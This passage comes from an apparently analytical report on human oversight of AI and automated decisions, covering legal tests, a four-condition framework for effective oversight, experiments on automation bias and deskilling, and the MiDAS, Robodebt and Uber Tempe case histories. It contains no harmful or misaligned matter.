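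These criteria apply to each decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because it happens long before anyone applies. The ICO also expects organisations to record what the reviewer did. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November, so the final criteria may differ.

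In the draft, the ICO does not treat a system as making a decision when it applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A welfare agency could argue that the program that stopped the family's housing benefit only compared wages with a limit. If that argument succeeded, the UK safeguards would not apply, although the family's loss would be the same. However, the ICO does count an automated assessment of benefit entitlement as a significant decision when it relies on profiling.

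Employers often overestimate how involved their staff are. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which examines automated recruitment, most employers described their tools as supporting decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. Two applicants for the same job can therefore have different legal positions, depending on whether a person properly considered their application.

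The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in its report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its statement that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations, which include an AI bill and a new regulator, do not bind the government. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for a government response passed without any commitments.

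### Four conditions for effective oversight

The legal tests are lists of abilities and circumstances, and they do not explain why those items belong together. Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

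1. **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option", much like the pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues warn about.
2. **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
3. **Self-control.** The person can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Someone too tired or bored to pay attention lacks self-control in this sense.
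4. **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Self-control here means guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. The fourth condition is necessary because a responsible person can still be a bad overseer. A racist who supervises university admissions may have all the required power and knowledge and use them to mark down the applicants whom oversight should protect.

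Article 14 covers the first three conditions fairly well. An overseer who understands the system and can interpret its output has epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop the system concern causal power and self-control. The Act barely addresses intentions, since it regulates people's actions, not their motives. This matters when an employer gives its reviewers a reason to accept the system's output.

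### Eighty files a day

The loan officer works for seven hours, excluding breaks, so she has five and a quarter minutes for each file. One applicant is a self-employed carpenter. A customer paid him in April for work he did in March, and the tool treats the month without payment as a fall in income. It recommends refusing the loan and shows a risk score with the three factors that contributed most to it. The explanation for the missing payment is in his bank statements, which take about 15 minutes to read.

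| Condition | The officer's position | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can reverse any recommendation, and the bank will follow her decision | Yes |
| Epistemic access | She sees the score and three factors, but seldom has time to check them | No, for most files |
| Self-control | She can work carefully in the morning but is exhausted by the last files | Doubtful late in the day |
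| Fitting intentions | She wants to be fair, but her bonus depends on reaching the target | Probably not when the two conflict |

The reviewer most clearly lacks epistemic access. If she spends 15 minutes on every file, she finishes only 28 of the 80. To finish them all, she can read the statements for 24 applicants and spend about a minute on each of the other 56. By the ICO's criteria, many of those 56 decisions would probably count as solely automated, even though she clicked on every one.

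Her intentions are at risk because the bank has given her two jobs that conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe the same problem for a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and select the candidates who look best. The report required for each reversal adds to the risk. If it takes 20 minutes, reversing one recommendation uses up the time for almost four other files, while agreeing takes no extra time. Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to justify oneself can have this effect, though it can also make people more careful. The bank could get an account of her decisions without discouraging reversals by asking for a sentence of explanation whether she agrees or reverses.

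The bank would have to give the officer more time, perhaps by sending her fewer files, and stop tying her bonus to the number she completes. More training would not solve the problem, because she may already know how to check an irregular income. The bank could also have her record her own view before she sees the tool's recommendation, which Sterz and colleagues suggest as a way to protect independent judgement.

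The four conditions also help a forum decide whom to question. If the officer had no realistic chance to discover the late payment, she was not morally responsible for missing it, and blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone. If she had seen the payment and confirmed the refusal anyway to protect her bonus, she would be responsible, though not solely. In both cases, the manager who set the target should have to explain it, because the manager could easily have calculated that 80 reviews in seven hours leaves about five minutes for each.

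Sterz and colleagues offer a way to think about oversight but not a way to measure it. They acknowledge that terms such as "sufficient" knowledge are vague, and they do not specify how effective oversight must be in a given setting. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the officer would pass with 40 files a day.

### What would show that a reviewer really decides?

Some parts of Article 14 are easy to inspect. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, such as confirming that an operator can take manual control at any time and that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements. The loan tool would pass the first check because its "reverse" button works, even if the officer lacked the time to find a reason to press it.

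*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a specific setting. According to the paper, standards bodies are expected to guide the choice of test. However, the European standard on oversight is not ready yet. Checklists are cheap and consistent, but they mostly verify that the conditions for oversight exist on paper. Experiments come closer to measuring what the law is meant to achieve, but their results apply to a particular combination of tool, staff and workload. For example, a provider that tests its product with officers who review 20 files a day could learn very little about how well oversight would work at a bank that requires 80.

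The most obvious statistic, how often reviewers reverse the machine's recommendations, is also ambiguous. If the loan tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer who checks 80 files a day would find no errors on about one day in five. Over 20 working days she should find about 32 errors in 1,600 files, so a month without any reversals would be suspicious. But a reviewer who reversed 32 recommendations at random would produce the same total, so an investigator has to know which reversals were right.

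Several kinds of evidence together would be more convincing:

- **Records of the work.** Logs can show whether the officer opened the bank statements and how long she spent on them. They can expose a review that never happened, though an open document does not prove that anyone read it.
- **Files with known errors.** The bank can insert test applications among the real ones and count how many mistakes she catches. She must not be able to recognise them, and the set should include correct recommendations, to reveal wrongful reversals.
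- **Independent second reviews.** Another officer, with enough time and no sight of the recommendation or the first decision, can reassess a random sample. Disagreements show where to look, although the second officer may be the one who is wrong.
- **Switched recommendations.** Using closed files, the bank can show some officers the tool's recommendation and others the opposite one. If officers refuse 85% of the applications marked "refuse" but only 10% of the same applications marked "approve", the label matters far more than the file.

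The last test comes closest to the legal question because it measures how much the outcome depends on the person. But a reviewer may reasonably give some weight to a tool that is usually right, so a small difference between the groups would not prove rubber-stamping. No EU or UK rule yet specifies what difference would be too large.

Regulators will soon have to decide what evidence of human review they accept. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment decisions as the topic of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Employers who say their hiring tools only support decisions may then have to show what their managers did with the candidates the tool ranked last.

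## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, miss many others, and change some of its correct answers to wrong ones. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, in which researchers know the right answers and control how often the machine errs. Evidence from hospitals and public agencies is more limited, partly because people there may never learn which decisions were wrong.

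Whether a reviewer succeeds also depends on the standard. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if together they do no worse than the person alone. A reviewer who corrects half the errors of a very bad system meets the first standard, but may fail the second if she would have made fewer errors working alone.

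### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues tested both standards in a laboratory experiment published on 13 November 2026. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, and 11 were more experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in validation.

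The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations by hand so that they became less accurate over time. The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people form their own view before a machine can influence it.

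Average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI's last ten were all wrong, participants must have rejected about 58% of those wrong recommendations. From the second block onwards, they met the first standard by doing better than the AI alone, but failed the second because they did worse than people who judged the same sounds without it.

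In the first block, the AI made one mistake in ten recommendations and participants averaged almost two, so some of them must have changed correct recommendations into wrong answers. Human review can therefore add errors, which a count of caught errors leaves out.

Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who had first formed their own view averaged 52.08% accuracy, against 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The forced group's unassisted accuracy in judging the sounds did not decline significantly over the experiment, but on balance their answers got worse once they had seen the AI's.

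Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. On a five-point scale, their average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03, even though the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Their confidence in their own answers fell by a similar amount. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine.

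The experiment was small and artificial. Participants had no patient to examine, and few real systems would fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The AI's accuracy and the pictures changed together in the last block, so their effects on the result there can't be separated. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, but tiredness probably doesn't explain the results, because unassisted accuracy held up. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to notice when a system goes wrong. Most of these participants did not, even though they could listen to every recording as often as they liked.

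### Discriminatory advice on hiring and lending

AI advice on jobs or loans can be unfair as well as wrong, and lawmakers often cite this risk as a reason for human oversight. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals correct such advice. Their paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes an online experiment from the summer of 2023 with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

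The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which tripled, and then chose how much to give back. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicant they picked had solved more sums or returned more money.

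The researchers divided the professionals into three groups of similar size. One group chose without any AI. A second had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Effect on choices by gender | Effect on choices by nationality |
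|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their choices took on the generic AI's preference for men. Yet they did not defer much to either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

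The reviewers largely ignored the generic AI but still picked up its bias. It pushed several thousand choices slightly in the same direction, which was enough to reverse their overall preference for women. An auditor who looked only at how often the reviewers disagreed with the AI would have thought they were judging independently.

The payment scheme limits what the experiment shows about oversight, because it rewarded the professionals for choosing applicants who performed well but not for being fair. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power to correct the AI and knew about its bias, but may have lacked fitting intentions. Many employers create the same conflict between performance and fairness, however. The 13 participants who joined follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override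 a recommendation.

The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion for reviewers whose main job is to find good applicants, but it did not include anyone whose job was to find discrimination.

### When people and AI do better together

Both experiments could be unrepresentative, so it helps to compare them with the wider literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together.

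The results are expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Zero means no difference. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the task was a decision | −0.27 |
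| The better of the two, when the task was to create something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The better of the two, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The last two rows matter most for oversight. The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

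Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. When the task was identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, while those who are bad at it have to guess and so discard good advice along with bad.

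This is awkward for laws that require human review, because organisations usually adopt an AI when they expect it to outperform their staff. The experiments also date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so it is probably now better than people at many of the tasks where people used to be better.

There are two reasons not to conclude that organisations should remove the reviewer. An average score treats all errors alike, so it is little evidence of whether a reviewer stops the few that would do the most damage. The results also varied enormously between experiments, which suggests that how people and machines work together matters a lot. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance.

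Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an explanation of the AI's answer or its level of confidence. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (September 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the review and suggested a possible reason, which is that participants had little chance to learn. In the typical experiment, people completed about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without finding out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which they did find out.

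When participants received this feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither effect was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with a *g* of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help only if people can find out, case by case, whether the AI's reasons are good.

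None of these experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The figure of 0.30 is based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Even if they are right, many workplaces cannot provide the feedback that a laboratory can. The loan officer with 80 files a day could learn from her mistaken approvals months later, but not from her mistaken refusals, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study similarly complained that without feedback they could not judge the AI's performance or their own.

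### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Several different processes can lead a reviewer to accept an error, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about another.

Automation bias is the best documented problem. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

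| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced reviewers did somewhat better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions in 30% of cases. Clinics would probably soon stop using a real product with that error rate, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would receive it.

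Warnings may not be enough to stop reviewers from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they knew the system was unreliable.

Anchoring is a related but more general effect. People who see a number or an answer before they make a judgement tend to stay close to it, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or a spinning wheel. Sterz and colleagues recommend having reviewers commit to a view before they see the machine's answer. This failed in the heart-sound experiment, so anchoring cannot have been the whole problem there. Participants gave up answers they had already settled on, which looks more like deference to a supposed authority. A single experiment with 24 people in each group does not rule out the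 remedy for other tasks, and Schlicker and colleagues point out that it might still help reviewers keep their skills.

Reviewers can also have a rational motive for agreeing with the machine. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker asks readers to imagine a doctor who overrules an AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. Agreeing may seem less risky to such a doctor. A bank that requires a written report for every reversal gives its loan officers the same motive, and training them in psychology would not remove it.

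*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a 2025 seminar at which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many supposedly new difficulties of overseeing AI already appear in research on earlier automation. The classic text in that research is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

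Bainbridge identified two reasons why operators are bad at monitoring automated systems and taking over when needed. Citing earlier studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. She also argued that people lose skills they do not use, but operators have to take over when the situation is abnormal and requires unusual skill. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

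Later experiments measured how much more often people miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In a thousand pictures, this comes to 35 missed tools in the first case and three in the second. If this roughly holds for reviewers, a more accurate machine may leave fewer errors uncorrected overall, but each error it does make is more likely to get past the person checking. An organisation could then wrongly credit human review for a real improvement in safety. People who approve long series of harmless actions by AI agents may face the same difficulty.

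Falling vigilance cannot explain the heart-sound results, because by the third block half the AI's answers were wrong. It better explains failures where a system has worked well for months. Those failures are the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory session of an hour or two.

### Does working with AI erode skill?

The evidence on skill comes from real workplaces, mainly colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps and adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera passes them.

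In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to Rogelberg (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

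The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience would lose a skill within three months. The doctors might instead have changed their habits, for instance by relying on the machine's prompts and searching less actively. That would still harm patients on days when the AI was unavailable, but it would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

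A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

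| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from it.

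The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer than the Polish study, which makes it the better test of lasting change. But it had so few doctors that it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies leave Bainbridge's prediction unproven for AI in colonoscopy. Neither lasted long enough to cover doctors who train with AI from the start and never acquire the skill, which may be the more serious case.

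### Errors that reviewers caught

Reviewers at work sometimes catch errors that a laboratory experiment might suggest they would miss. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to open an investigation. Because of a technical fault, the software sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

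The call screeners missed some errors, and nobody had told them about the fault, but they had information that the score left out. They had heard what the caller said, and they could look at the family's records. If a score seemed far too low for the story they had heard, they had a specific reason to doubt it. The heart-sound participants had only the recording, the picture and a few details about the patient, so they had nothing else to consult when the AI disagreed with them.

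A clerk who checked the stopped housing benefit would have been in a position more like the Allegheny staff's, because a call to the employer would have settled whether the second wage entry was a mistake. The loan officer could be in that position too, if she had time to read the carpenter's bank statements.

People who are willing to overrule a machine do not necessarily judge well. Some of the oldest field data on overriding comes from hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, depending on the study. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing irrelevant warnings may also dismiss one that matters.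 This is the opposite of the mistake the radiologists made in the mammogram experiment. To correct it, a hospital would have to send fewer warnings rather than urge its staff to be more sceptical.

Reviewers have the fewest clues to a machine's mistakes when its work looks exactly like a colleague's. In a trial presented in November 2026, cardiologists checked draft reports on ultrasound scans of the heart, some written by an AI and others by people. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that the AI's interpretations were no worse than the human ones by the trial's standard, and that the cardiologists could not tell which drafts were which. This is good news for patients as long as the AI works, but if it began to fail, the cardiologists could not rely on a draft's style to notice. They would have to find the error by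 looking at the scan again, which would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

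## Who answered when oversight failed?

Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss a machine's errors, but nobody has to answer for a mistake made in a laboratory. The consequences of a real failure depend on courts, auditors, ministers and the press, so the evidence comes from case histories. Four much-discussed cases involve an unemployment agency in Michigan, a debt-recovery scheme in Australia, a test car in Arizona and a missile strike in Iran. In each, oversight failed in at least one of Verdiesen's three layers: the machine, the people who used it or the institutions above them.

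### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The state's technology department described the system as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The broadcaster reports that MiDAS would approve and pay a claim, later deny it, and then charge the recipient with misrepresentation.

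Until August 2015, MiDAS made many of these findings without any human backup, some in cases dating back to 2007. The agency demanded the money back and added large penalties. Government Technology reports that some of the people the agency falsely accused also faced criminal charges.

The program flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state re-examined some of the automated findings and concluded that 93% of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which its staff had some involvement. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to interim figures from the State of Michigan (2017).

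The error rate was about half as high in cases with staff involvement. That involvement may explain part of the difference, but nobody assigned the cases at random, and the ones that reached staff may have differed from the rest. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from an investigation to a click, and the same doubt applies to the health insurer Cigna's claim reviews. Even 47.5% is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. If it had held for all 28,000 cases, the agency would have had to reverse about 13,300 of them.

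The state's figures also suggest why the staff missed so much. In 72% of the reversals in this group, the agency had averaged people's quarterly wages. Suppose someone earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other nine weeks. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming benefits. Staff who check the division will find it correct. To catch the error, they would have to question the agency's method or ask the employer which weeks the person worked.

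Judges noticed the problem early. In April 2014, administrative law judge Winston Wheaton wrote that one claimant's fraud finding had resulted from "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Government Technology found references to the data problem in many appeal decisions. But an appeal decides only one person's case, and the agency continued to issue automated findings for more than 15 months after Wheaton's decision.

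In 2015, claimants filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, accusing the agency of denying them due process. While the suit was under way, the State of Michigan announced that the agency had finished its own review and begun refunding more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed. By then, the governor had named new leaders for the agency. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

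The two sides agreed on a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and the Michigan Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). About 3,000 people shared the money, roughly $6,700 each on average before legal fees (Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024)). The agency had first estimated that the automated findings affected more than 40,000 people. After hearing from a woman who objected to the settlement because it had rejected her claim, the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering everything for those they could properly represent under limits set by the state's Supreme Court (MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024)).

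The agency therefore answered as an organisation, which is one of Bovens's ways of addressing the problem of many hands. Claimants received money, some more than eight years after they sued. But a settlement ends a case before a trial can establish which officials decided to do without human checks, and why. The fully automated findings had no human layer of oversight. Appeal judges provided the institutional layer, but they could correct the agency only one case at a time.

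### Robodebt

Australia made a similar averaging error on a much larger scale. The Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, aimed to reclaim benefits that the government believed it had overpaid since mid-2010. The Department of Human Services compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. Where it had no other evidence, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

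A simplified example shows how this creates a debt. A student receives benefits for 13 fortnights, during which she earns nothing and reports this correctly. She then leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in all. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

- Her averaged income is 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
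- At that income, her benefit should have been (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 lower each fortnight.
- Over the 13 fortnights on benefits, her "debt" is 425 × 13 = A$5,525.

She owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only when someone earns about the same amount all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs. It is particularly unlikely for students, because Australia's tax year and academic year do not coincide, according to an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry.

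Before Robodebt, staff followed up such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The new scheme left recipients to explain the difference, often for jobs they had left years earlier. If they could not, or never saw the letter, the department used the averaged figure. This saved the department the cost of checking and required people who owed nothing to prove it.

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. In 2017 the welfare agency Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of one of them, Felicity de Somerville. Mothers later testified about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

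Several institutions could have stopped the scheme sooner. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on income averaging, and regulatory and oversight agencies held several inquiries, but the scheme continued (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). As in Michigan, the department kept its method despite rulings on individual cases.

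A much more powerful forum followed in August 2022, when a new government set up a Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes. She heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface to her report, Holmes writes that she was startled by how many ways the scheme had failed the public interest besides its unreliable method.

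The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One of the two was Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services. Information Age reports that the investigators found he had intentionally misled officials at another department during the preparation of a cabinet submission in 2015. The four cleared included Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister.

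The anti-corruption body decided not to refer anyone for prosecution, which de Somerville called "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026). In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission had also recommended investigations by the federal police and other bodies. The government has since published that chapter, and all of those investigations are over, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

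The government settled a class action by victims in 2020 by refunding or cancelling the debts and paying A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Robodebt lacked the person who used to check the calculation, and no institution was both willing and able to stop the unlawful method while it was in use. It had no gap in the technical layer in Verdiesen's sense, since anyone with the tax record could reproduce the calculation.

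### The Tempe crash

The Michigan and Australian systems ran with little or no human checking. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 had a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. Her death was the first in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019).

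The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. But Uber's software could classify people as pedestrians only if they were near a crosswalk, so for the next five seconds it switched between treating her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*).

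Uber had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour. The company relied on the operator to pay attention and step in, as KQED reports from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The operator was watching a video on her phone. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on human vigilance does not explain her inattention.

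The NTSB examined Uber as closely as the car. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each test vehicle from two to one, while its competitor Cruise still used two. Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This estimate, though Uber's own, suggests that the sensors had provided enough information to avoid the crash.

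In its final report, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

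All three layers had therefore failed. The software could not recognise a pedestrian in an ordinary situation, the operator was not watching, and neither the company nor the state had made sure that she was watching.

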